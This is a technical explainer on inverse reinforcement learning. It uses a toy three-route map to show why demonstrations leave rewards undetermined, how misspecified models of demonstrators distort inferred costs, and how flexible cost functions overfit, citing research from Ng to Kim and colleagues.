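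A strictly optimal demonstrator takes the road every time, whether the trees cost 0.1 more than the road or 1,000 more. The learner can therefore conclude only that the trees cost at least as much as the road. Cao and colleagues mention two other rewards that fit optimal behavior. One is constant, and the other is zero for every action the demonstrator avoids and any positive number for the action it takes. The learner can infer the size of a preference only from how often the demonstrator departs from it, so the estimate depends on how the learner models those departures.

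### Which ambiguities matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which changes to a reward would leave the data unchanged, for sources that include demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of paths. It compares these with the changes that would not affect the result of a given use of the reward. When the data cannot distinguish between two rewards, the ambiguity does no harm if both give the same result in the intended use.

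For the three routes, some changes to the costs have these effects:

| Change to the costs | Best route, same map | Share of trips on each route, same map | Best route, new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every cost | Same | Different | Same |
| Raise each tree cell from 3 to 5 | Same | Different | May differ |
| Move 0.5 from the last road cell to the first | Same | Same | May differ |
| Change the cost of unreachable ground | Same | Same | May differ |

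If the learner knows how consistent a maximum entropy demonstrator is, the demonstrator's choices rule out doubling the costs or raising the cost of trees, because either change would alter the share of trips that take each route. A strictly optimal demonstrator's choices rule out none of the four changes, because all four leave the best route on the original map unchanged. This doesn't matter if the robot will only drive on that map, but one of the main arguments for learning a reward instead of a policy is that a reward can transfer to new maps.

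### Moving cost along the road

Suppose the learner gives the five road cells costs of 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The total is still 5, so if the costs for the trees and the rocks are right, it predicts the same behaviour as the true costs. The last cell is too low by 0.5, which cancels the extra 0.5 on the first. Nobody could leave or join the road in between, so no demonstration could expose the error.

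Now someone opens a shortcut from the start to the beginning of the last road cell. The shortcut itself has a cost of 4.2, which is given to the planner.

| Costs used | Road | Trees or rocks | Shortcut plus last road cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 5 | 12 | 4.2 + 1 = 5.2 |
| Learned costs | 5 | 12 | 4.2 + 0.5 = 4.7 |

The robot takes the shortcut because it avoids the cost added early on the road but still benefits from the reduction later. The shortcut's true cost is 5.2 instead of 5. The loss is small here, but the learner could have shifted any amount of cost along the road. With costs of 4, 1, 1, 1 and −2, the original total would still be 5, but the shortcut would appear to cost 2.2.

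This is consistent with a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, which Cao and colleagues discuss, that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. That result applies when the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition, including new ones. Doing this on the new map would also give the robot a penalty of 0.5 for joining the road from the shortcut, which would bring its total back to 5.2. The learner, however, has stored a single number for each cell, and those numbers include the shaping terms for the old connections but not for the new one.

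### The cost function as an assumption

This error can't occur if the cost depends only on brightness, because all five road cells have a brightness of 0.5 and must cost the same. It becomes possible if the cost can also depend on position. Both kinds of function can fit the demonstrations perfectly, so the demonstrations can't determine which is right. Choosing the class of functions a learner searches therefore means making an assumption about what the demonstrator cares about.

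Restricting the inputs doesn't always determine the costs, though. Suppose a learner's only input is brightness, and each alternative on the original map is known to cost 7 more than the road. If a road cell costs y and any other cell costs x, then 4x − 5y = 7. The true costs, x = 3 and y = 1, satisfy this equation, but so do x = 4.25 and y = 2, which give totals of 17 for each alternative and 10 for the road. On the later map, where the road takes 9 cells, a robot using the second pair of costs would leave the road, because its totals would be 17 for the alternative and 18 for the road. The true totals are 12 and 9, so it should have stayed. This robot would also take the shortcut, which it would calculate to cost 6.2 instead of 10.

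Real systems usually train one cost function on many maps or many pairs of start and goal, which adds equations that the costs must satisfy. How much this helps depends on the function's inputs. The convolutional networks of Wulfmeier and colleagues apply the same filters everywhere, so they can assign different costs to two road cells only if the cells' surroundings look different. The largest Google Maps model has a separate parameter for each road segment. If two segments follow each other with no junction between them, past trips don't determine how their combined cost is split. The split starts to matter when a new road joins at the point where the two segments meet.

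In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) make the related point that a reward that is a weighted sum of given features is easier to identify when there are fewer features. But the given features may not capture the true reward. If drivers dislike the last stretch of the road because it passes a school, a cost based only on brightness can't represent that, and the costs of the road cells would seem more certain than they are. An expressive model could represent the dislike, but it could also infer one that the drivers never had.

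### Choosing one reward from the set

A learner can always adopt a rule that picks one reward. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares criterion to define a unique reward for each policy, giving them a precise target for measuring estimation errors. They state that this picks one of the compatible rewards but does not remove the ambiguity. Their estimate could match that target exactly and still differ from what the demonstrator wanted.

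A fact about the task, such as the known reward of GenPQR's reference action, can narrow down the reward further. Kang describes a classic economic study of when a bus company replaces engines, in which the known reward is the payoff of replacing an engine. On the road, only one action is available in each state between the start and the goal, so knowing its reward in every state would mean already knowing the cost of each cell.

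*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of normalisation to transfer. Demonstrations come from a source environment, such as a test track, and the robot must act in a target environment, such as city streets. The usual procedure estimates the reward and then plans with it. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, so that small errors in the source equations have less effect on the target result. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported their analysis. However, with unlimited data the two procedures give the same answer, so solving the equations jointly can't correct a false normalisation.

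### Rewards that depend only on the state

AIRL tries to separate the reward from the shaping term during training, with one network g for the reward and another, h, for the potential. Kang sets out the conditions under which this works:

1. The true reward depends only on the state, and so do g and h.
2. Each action has a certain outcome.
3. Every state can follow some state and precede another, and the states are linked in the way described below.
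4. Training reaches its exact optimum, where g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) equals log π(a | s) on every possible transition.

Under these conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant. To see why, let δ be the error in g, and Δ the difference between h and the true value function. The true reward and value function also satisfy the equation in condition 4, and subtracting one version from the other leaves

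δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0

for every possible move from s to s′. The first two terms don't depend on where the robot goes next. Δ must therefore have the same value at all the states that the robot can reach from s in one move. Call two states linked if a robot can reach either of them in one move from some common state. If chains of such links connect all the states, Δ is the same everywhere, and δ is then constant too.

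The three-route map fails this test. The robot can reach the first cell of each route from the start, so those three cells are linked. But the second road cell can be reached only from the first, which leads nowhere else, so the second cell has no link to any other state. The costs of 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 depend only on the state, and AIRL could still return them.

An open grid can also fail if the robot can move to any of the four neighbouring cells but can never stay where it is. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour, so an increase in the cost of black cells and a suitable decrease in the cost of white ones cancel along every path. The links connect only cells of the same colour. Letting the robot wait joins the two groups, because from a black cell it can then reach both that cell and its white neighbours.

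Random outcomes make the condition stricter. Suppose one action leads to the middle of three places, and another leads to the left or the right place with equal probability. A potential of 0 on the left, 1 in the middle and 2 on the right has an average of 1 after either action, so comparing the two actions can't rule out this potential. Kang shows that when outcomes are random, the reward is identifiable only if the available actions differ enough to rule out every potential that isn't constant.

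Requiring the reward to depend only on the state also excludes many applications. For example, the taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues included a cost for each kind of turn, and this cost depends on the action. If the reward network can depend on actions, all the ambiguity of potential shaping returns.

### Several environments or experts

Demonstrations in a second environment can settle some of the costs that the first leaves undetermined. If the demonstrator also drives on the map with the shortcut, the true costs predict 1.22 road trips for each shortcut trip, while the learned costs predict 1.35 shortcut trips for each road trip. Because the cost of the shortcut is known, the demonstrator's actual choices show that the last road cell costs 1. To find how the remaining cost of 4 divides among the first four cells, the learner would need maps with junctions at other points along the road.

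Rolland and colleagues give a general test. Two demonstrators share a reward but act in environments with different transition probabilities, different discount factors or both. Applying the theorem to each of them gives two expressions for the same reward:

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

The policies are known, but the two value functions are not. They have 2n values in total for n states, and each state-action pair gives one equation. If 2n − 1 of these equations are independent, the reward is determined up to a constant; otherwise, further ambiguity remains. The constant doesn't matter if the problem goes on forever or always lasts the same number of steps. It could matter in route planning, because adding a constant cost to every cell penalises longer routes. Modelling the goal as a state where the robot stays forever at zero cost determines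 the constant.

Two demonstrators with different discount factors can be enough to determine the costs, even in a single environment, if their actions lead to sufficiently varied states. The three-route map has 15 states, counting the start and the goal, and meeting this condition would require 14 independent comparisons between the outcomes of actions. The choice of route at the start provides only two, and the other states offer no choice, so demonstrations from a patient driver and an impatient one would still leave the costs undetermined.

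If cost depends only on brightness, a second map is enough to determine x and y. The original map gave 4x − 5y = 7. On the map with a 9-cell road, the alternatives cost 3 more than the road, so 4x − 9y = 3. Subtracting gives 4y = 4, so y = 1 and x = 3. A map with 10 road cells and 8 cells on each alternative would not have helped, because its equation, 8x − 10y = 14, is the original one doubled.

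Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments the demonstrations cover. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes a variable that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. A driver may hate rain, but if rain is equally unpleasant everywhere, including at the goal, the driver's choice of route won't show it. The driver's choices can still reveal how much worse rain makes driving over rocks. If the robot can't affect the weather either, the missing information doesn't change its best route. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which demonstrations from several experts are enough to act optimally in a new environment without determining the whole reward.

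All these results hold only if the demonstrators have the same reward. If one driver avoids woods and another enjoys them, a single reward inferred from both drivers' choices mixes their preferences and may fit neither. The learner must also know each environment's transition probabilities and each demonstrator's discount factor. The test counts independent equations, and Rolland and colleagues warn that tiny errors in the transition probabilities can change the count.

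### Choosing which environments to demonstrate in

Two environments may differ enough to satisfy the test but too little to give a reliable estimate. If the road in the second map were 5.1 cells long instead of 9, the equations would still give y = 1. But an error of 0.05 in the measured cost gap would change the estimate of y by 0.5, compared with 0.0125 for the 9-cell road.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the learner chooses the environment for the expert's next demonstration. This makes sense when changing the environment is easier than getting another demonstration. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. According to Villin and colleagues, two members of their group had already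 shown that a reward transfers only to environments that depend on parts of the reward similar enough to those the demonstrations reveal. The new method selects environments where demonstrations would reveal the parts still missing.

It measures information by how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond to a small change in the reward. A choice between routes of nearly equal cost is therefore more informative than an obvious one. On the original map, the demonstrator takes the road 99.8 per cent of the time, so a small change in the cost gap between routes would barely affect its choices. On the map with a 9-cell road, it takes the road 90.9 per cent of the time, and each trip provides about 45 times as much information about the gap. If changing part of the reward would have no effect on behaviour, that part can't be inferred from demonstrations in that environment, because of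 potential shaping or because the relevant states are out of reach.

The algorithm works in two phases:

1. It asks for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its reward estimate is good enough to guide the selection.
2. In every later round, it finds the environment that would add the most information relative to what it already has, asks for demonstrations there and updates the estimate.

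Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the learned reward, in the worst of the available environments, falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, some loss may remain however long the learner continues, because the available environments may never reveal everything that matters there. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations to learn an equally transferable reward than the alternatives, which were imitation learning, other IRL methods and an earlier method that designs environments without such a guarantee.

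The theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner knows how consistent the expert is. If the expert is less than optimal under the assumed model, the guarantee includes an additional error that grows with the shortfall. The theory doesn't cover a deep network that learns its own features, and it can't reveal a preference that the known features leave out.

### Comparing rewards without counting harmless differences

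Some distances between rewards ignore differences that never affect behaviour. One of them, EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, first removes potential shaping. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) of each transition with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the researcher draws the states S and S′ and the action A at random from chosen distributions. If someone adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, all the terms with Φ cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor, and 1 for exact opposites.

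EPIC draws next states without checking whether the environment allows those transitions. It therefore finds a difference between the true road costs and the costs 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, although both sets give the same behaviour on the original map. That difference is a useful warning if new connections may appear, but EPIC can exaggerate it if they never will.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites STARC as a general framework for measuring differences between rewards that can take the environment's transitions into account. For each of two rewards, one version of STARC calculates how much better or worse each action is than the average under a fixed policy, including later rewards. It rescales each list of numbers to length 1 and measures the distance between the two lists, which is at most 2. A small distance limits how much a robot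 can lose in that environment by following one reward instead of the other.

With a policy that picks each route equally often, the STARC distance between the true and the learned road costs is 0 on the original map and about 0.05 on the map with the shortcut. The distance between the true costs and the brightness-only costs of 2 and 4.25 is also 0 on the original map, but 0.31 with the shortcut. A robot makes the same mistake with either set of learned costs and loses the same 0.2. The distance is larger for the brightness-only costs because it reflects the costs of all the routes, and those costs greatly exaggerate the shortcut's advantage over the road.

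Both measures ignore the scale of the rewards, so two rewards at a distance of 0 can give quite different forecasts of how many drivers will take each route. The true reward of human demonstrators is unknown, but researchers can still compare two learned rewards, such as those from networks with different starting weights. A large distance would show that training hasn't settled on one reward, but a small one could also mean that both networks make the same mistake.

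## When the demonstrator's mistakes are read as preferences

Demonstrations leave part of the reward undetermined even if the learner models the demonstrator correctly. If the learner models the demonstrator incorrectly, it can also become confident in the wrong reward.

Suppose a driver makes ten trips on the original three-route map: eight along the road, two through the trees and none over the rocks. The driver's real costs are 5 for the road, 6.39 for the trees and 4 for the rocks, so the rocks are the best route. But the driver wrongly believes the rocks are impassable and so never considers them.

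Four times as many trips took the road as the trees, so a maximum entropy learner with a separate cost for each kind of ground correctly infers that the trees cost ln 4, or about 1.39, more. Since no trip crossed the rocks, a higher cost for them always fits the data better, and the learner raises it without limit. The learned costs therefore represent the driver's false belief as an extreme dislike of rocks. A penalty on large costs would keep the rocks' cost finite, but its value would depend on the penalty, not on the driver.

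The error does not show in the fit, because the model can match the driver's shares arbitrarily closely, even on new trips by the same driver. More data strengthens the error, because each trip without rocks makes a moderate cost for them less plausible. A cost that gave the rocks a 10 per cent chance on each trip would lead to no crossings in ten trips about 35 per cent of the time, but to none in a hundred trips only about 0.003 per cent of the time. A robot with the learned costs takes the road at a cost of 5, or the trees at 6.39 if the road closes. A driver with the demonstrator's preferences but correct beliefs would cross the rocks on 68 per cent of trips, even with the road open.

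If the learner accounted for the false belief, it would leave the rocks out of the partition function. The gap of ln 4 would stay the same, but the cost of the rocks would no longer affect the likelihood. The learner would then have no estimate of that cost, which is correct because the trips contain no information about how much the driver minds the rocks.

Less extreme errors also distort the costs. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck on the rocks, which would cost an extra 50, when the real chance is 1 per cent. The driver adds 5 to the cost of that route. A learner that uses the real probability accounts for only 0.5 of this and attributes the other 4.5 to a dislike of rocks.

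### One behaviour, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a learner can't separate the driver's mistakes from the driver's preferences using behaviour alone, even if it tries to infer both together. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into a policy, including all the person's biases and false beliefs. A reward and planner explain the behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces the observed policy.

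For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every state therefore rules out no reward. Three absurd pairs explain a driver who always takes the road:

1. The driver has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that takes the road regardless of the reward.
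2. The driver gets a reward of 1 for whatever the driver in fact does in each state and 0 for anything else, and always picks the highest immediate reward.
3. The driver gets −1 for whatever the driver in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always picks the lowest immediate reward.

When the choice model is correct, demonstrations in more environments can remove much of the remaining ambiguity, but they don't remove the ambiguity caused by an unknown planner, which could behave in any way in the new environments too. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the problem to David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. They also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about a robot that can't determine the reward. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward.

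When explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates an object. For any pair that explains the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair can have a much shorter program than the policy itself. But adding a few lines to a program for the policy is enough to generate any of the absurd pairs, so they are among the simplest explanations available.

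Favouring simple explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. In the ten-trip example, the reversed driver finds the road more costly than the trees by ln 4 but chooses routes with probabilities proportional to exp(C) instead of exp(−C), so the predicted shares of road and tree trips are the same.

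These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest possible program, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. They found similar results with measures that include running time.

Their further claim, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, is only a conjecture. The evidence is that human biases take a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include details like these. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements. Even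 if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity would still give a learner no reason to choose a reward over its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people regularly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Maximum entropy IRL includes one, that people choose an option more often the more they prefer it. This rules out the opposite driver but leads to the false conclusion about the rocks. To avoid that conclusion, the learner needs a further assumption, for example that drivers often don't know which ground is passable.

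Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker, her opponent Bob bets confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win, or she may want to please Bob and think, from his behaviour, that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are good or bad. For a human brain, someone would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

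### Which errors in the choice model are tolerable

Every choice model is somewhat wrong about people, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) suppose that the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour by one rule while the learner assumes another. With unlimited data, the learner returns a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under the rule it assumed. They ask whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

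The comparison covers three standard rules for how a demonstrator chooses actions: perfect optimality, maximum causal entropy, and Boltzmann rationality. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β sets how consistent the demonstrator is and Q is calculated as if all later choices were perfect. In the causal entropy model, later choices are noisy too.

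| Assumed rule | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Wrong weight on entropy only |

If the robot only needs the best policy for the same environment, it can often assume the Boltzmann rule even when the demonstrator doesn't follow it. Suppose a driver takes the best route 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, regardless of their costs. The learner correctly identifies the best route but wrongly concludes that the other two are equally good, so it can't tell which to take if the best one closes. The driver with the false belief about the rocks does not meet even the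 looser condition, because that driver never takes the best route.

None of the three rules is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, and a driver who believes the rocks are impassable is planning with wrong transition probabilities. In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate expected small errors to have small effects, but their framework could only classify two rewards as equivalent or not. They returned to the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a STARC distance, scaled here to run from 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike to 1 for exact opposites. They prove that, however small the error in the discount factor or transition probabilities, no distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards can be guaranteed.

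Suppose a driver can give up 95 units of reward now to gain 99 one step later. With a discount of 0.95, the trade is worth 0.95 × 99 − 95 = −0.95, so a maximum entropy driver declines it about 72 per cent of the time. A learner given the correct loss but assuming a discount of 0.94 infers a later gain of 100.05. A robot that then plans with the correct discount values the trade at +0.05 and accepts it. If the later gain were 90, the same mistake would change the trade's value only from −9.5 to −8.6, and the robot would still decline. A small error in the discount is therefore most dangerous when large amounts nearly cancel. This matters in practice because, as Skalse and Abate point out, published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

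They also consider a demonstrator whose action probabilities are always close to those the learner expects. Even this doesn't guarantee a small distance between the inferred and true rewards if the rule for choosing actions changes smoothly with the reward, as it does in Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. If the road and the trees are the only routes and the road costs 0.01 less, the driver takes it 50.25 per cent of the time. If it costs 0.01 more, the share is 49.75 per cent. The behaviour is almost identical, but the two rewards are opposites and so have a distance of 1. Confusing them does little harm if the driver really is almost indifferent, but a driver who cares about the route but pays little attention could produce the same shares.

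These are worst-case results over a very large set of possible rewards. Skalse and Abate note in the 2022 paper that restricting the set can remove the counterexamples. For instance, if only a single transition has a non-zero reward, the discount no longer affects which policies are optimal. Expressive reward models are designed to avoid such restrictions, so the counterexamples are more likely to apply to them.

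Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also find that a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They give more weight to their second result, that under certain assumptions the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, so every improvement in the model of human behaviour would tighten the limit on the reward error. They tested their theory on discrete and continuous control tasks, with simulated and human data.

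One of their assumptions is strong log-concavity, which means roughly that the log-likelihood must curve downwards by at least some fixed amount as the reward changes. This holds well enough for the road and the trees in the ten-trip example. If the true share of tree trips were 19 per cent instead of 20, the inferred gap would change by only 0.06. For the rocks, the curve is almost flat. Lowering their probability from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent raises their inferred cost by 2.3 but hardly changes the model's predictions. Skalse and Abate object in the 2024 paper that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds, and assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have. They also criticise using ordinary distance between lists of reward values, since two rewards can be close by that measure and rank policies in opposite orders.

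### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Rawat and Rust describe both IRL and its counterpart in economics as assuming that people maximise expected reward *given their beliefs* about what their actions will do. Most IRL methods use the environment's actual transition probabilities as those beliefs. A learner could instead consider several possible beliefs and weigh them against the data. For the ten trips, three explanations are:

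| Explanation | Road | Trees | Rocks | Probability of the ten trips in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the rocks are impassable | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0067 |
| Knows they are passable, hates rocks | 0.80 | 0.20 | Almost 0 | 0.0067 |
| Knows they are passable, minds rocks as much as trees | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.0011 |

The trips are equally likely under the first two explanations and about six times less likely under the third. By Bayes' theorem, the learner's odds between the first two stay the same as before the first trip. Someone has to supply those starting odds, so they are a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

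More trips can help distinguish a false belief from a dislike of rocks if the driver's beliefs change first. Suppose another vehicle crosses the rocks in front of the driver. If the false belief was the explanation and the rocks cost 4, the driver should now cross them on 68 per cent of trips, and ten more trips without a crossing would have a probability of about 1 in 100,000. If the driver hates rocks, their behaviour should not change. This test assumes that the driver noticed the other vehicle and drew the right conclusion from it.

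Armstrong and Mindermann describe 2015 work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards. The researchers have to list the possible biases in advance, and a bias missing from the list could still end up in the inferred reward. A more flexible method starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to the data, but it assumes that people are close to noisily rational.

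### Paths that no cost function can explain

Poor demonstrations distort the costs learned by LEARCH, the boosting method used on the Crusher vehicle, even though it doesn't model the demonstrator's reasoning. Ratliff and colleagues found that people often draw paths a few per cent longer than necessary. In a typical example, the path goes very far around an obstacle on uniform grass. If the learner's input features are the same for all the grass, no positive cost makes the longer path optimal.

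Suppose the drawn path covers 12 cells of grass and the planner's path covers 10. The net count for grass, the planner's visits minus the demonstrator's, is −2 in every round, so LEARCH keeps lowering the cost of grass. This can prevent it from reproducing other demonstrations. If another person follows a track for 6 cells to avoid 4 cells of grass, the learner has to keep the cost of grass high to match that path. That demonstration contributes +4 to the count as long as the planner still crosses the grass, but three wasteful paths like the first contribute −6 in total. The robot then learns to cut across the grass, although one demonstrator clearly avoided it and the others had no particular preference for it.

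Ratliff and colleagues therefore normalise the gradient. They divide the visitation counts of each path by the overall size of its list of counts before subtracting one list from the other:

U\* / ‖U\*‖ − Uᴰ / ‖Uᴰ‖,

where U\* lists the planner's counts for each kind of ground and Uᴰ the demonstrator's. In the wasteful example both lists contain only grass, so each becomes 1 after the division and the difference is zero. When the two paths cross different ground, the normalised update still points in a direction that reduces the original objective, as Ratliff and colleagues prove with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Like their proof for the exponential update, this one doesn't cover fitted functions.

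A second change deals with small slips. A person drawing a path may clip the edge of an obstacle, which suggests that crossing the obstacle has a low cost. Ratliff and colleagues put a corridor around the drawn path and require only the lowest-cost path inside the corridor, rather than the drawn path itself, to have the lowest cost overall. That path can go around the obstacle, so the learner no longer lowers the obstacle's cost because of the slip. This makes the objective non-convex, because the lowest-cost path in the corridor depends on the current costs, but they report that the solutions were still satisfactory with more than a few examples. They also suggest corridors that narrow where precision matters, or several separate corridors when an expert considers two routes equally good.

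They tested both changes on overhead navigation data by measuring the loss on separate validation paths. Normalisation lowered the loss, and so did the corridor, provided it wasn't too wide. They also chose the corridor's width by validation.

With normalisation, the learner ignores extra length over similar ground. If the person had a reason for the wide berth, such as fear of the obstacle tipping over, the learner discards that information. The corridor helps only when mistakes are small and close to the intended path. Neither change helps with the false belief about the rocks, because ordinary costs can explain the road trips perfectly and no narrow corridor around the road contains the route over the rocks.

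### Bounding the mistakes instead of modelling them

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the choice model with a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. For each demonstrator, someone specifies ε, the most reward that the demonstrator's behaviour loses compared with the best possible policy. The learner keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator's loss is at most their ε. These conditions are linear inequalities, so standard software can handle them for small problems, and Kim and colleagues add a version with function approximation for large ones. Because doubling a reward function doubles every loss, they fix the scale by requiring its values to be non-negative and add up to 1.

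In the ten-trip example, setting the cost of the road to 5 is an easier way to fix the scale. Suppose the learner also knows that the trees cost 6.39. The driver's average cost is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 6.39 = 5.28. If the declared limit is 1.3, the best route costs at least 3.98, and so do the rocks. There is no upper bound, because the driver's behaviour is consistent with any higher cost. This range is more cautious than the maximum entropy answer, and it includes the true cost of 4.

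If we add a second driver who always crosses the rocks and loses at most 0.2, the rocks can cost at most 5.2, which leaves a range from 3.98 to 5.2. This range doesn't depend on how many trips each driver contributes, but a maximum entropy learner's estimate does. If the learner pooled the first driver's ten trips with ten by the second, it would infer that the rocks cost 0.22 less than the road. With only one trip by the second driver, it would infer that they cost 2.08 more.

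Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards, as the method only adds conditions. They also bound how much the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward that remains:

loss ≤ min {‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε},

where d\* lists the optimal policy's visitation counts, scaled to add up to 1, and the minimum runs over all demonstrators and mixtures of them, with d and ε averaged in the same proportions. The bound is small if some mixture comes close to optimal behaviour and has a small declared loss. A second theorem doesn't need anyone to be close to optimal. It requires that for every seriously wrong reward, there is a demonstrator who would lose more than the declared limit if that reward were true. This works only if the limits are fairly tight.

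Kim and colleagues construct cases in which the first bound is as small as desired but two established methods stay wrong by a fixed amount. One method is maximum entropy with a separate consistency level for each demonstrator, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. The cases prove that both methods can fail in this way, but they don't show how often this happens with real data. Kim and colleagues also report better results than these kinds of baselines in grid worlds and in fine-tuning a language model.

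The remaining set can still contain useless rewards, such as a constant one, so the learner needs a rule for choosing from the set. The method also depends on valid limits. A supervisor who considered the first driver quite competent might declare a limit of 0.5. The inferred cost of the rocks would then have to be at least 4.78, which excludes the true cost of 4. The limit would have to be at least 1.28 to allow for what the driver loses per trip because of the false belief, but a supervisor who shared that belief would have no reason to set it that high.

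## Overfitting and wrong generalisation in flexible reward models

Even if the learner has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses, a cost function can fit every demonstration and still be wrong about terrain that none of them involved. The boosted cost function in the three-route example has this problem. In two rounds, LEARCH split the brightness scale at 0.3 and 0.7, which gave road cells a cost of 0.37 and all other cells a cost of 1. The second split could have been anywhere between the brightness of the road cells, 0.5, and that of the rock cells, 0.9, without changing the costs on the original map. The tree-fitting program used 0.7 only because it is the midpoint.

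Suppose the robot then gets a map with a fourth route of four cells, each of brightness 0.65. The demonstration gives no reason to prefer a split at 0.7 or at 0.6, but the choice changes the robot's route. With the split at 0.7, these cells cost as much as road cells, so the new route costs 1.47 and the robot takes it instead of the road, which costs 1.84. With the split at 0.6, they cost as much as rocks, so the new route costs 4 and the robot stays on the road.

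More trips on the original map would not help, because that map has no cells of this brightness. Demonstrations on maps with cells between 0.5 and 0.9 would narrow down where the split should be. This error differs from potential shaping, which can leave costs undetermined even along a road that people drive every day.

### Rigid and flexible cost functions

A more rigid function has no splits to misplace, but it may be unable to represent the objective. Training then finds the weights that best fit the data, and those weights can be misleading. For example, with brightness as its only feature, the maximum entropy model made the rocks the most likely route.

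A very flexible cost function can fit the demonstrator's slips as well as their preferences. If one driver accidentally clips a rock cell of brightness 0.87, a decision tree with many leaves can assign a low cost to brightness values from 0.86 to 0.88, and so fit the slip as if it were a preference. A robot with this cost function would go out of its way to cross such cells on a new map.

Models with separate parameters for each demonstrator can overfit in another way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) describes a method that learns one shared reward and, for each demonstrator, a deviation from it. If neural networks represent both, the learner could set the shared reward to zero and explain each person's behaviour by their deviation alone. This would fit the data, but the shared reward would contain no information about the task they had in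 common. The method therefore penalises the squared size of the deviations.

Ratliff and colleagues compared four ways of fitting the function h in each round of LEARCH on their overhead navigation data: linear functions, neural networks, regression trees, and linear functions with an occasional regression tree. The nonlinear functions often did better on the training paths but worse on separate validation paths. Linear functions with a handful of simple trees did well on both and were the best choice overall. They report this without figures, so the size of the differences is unclear.

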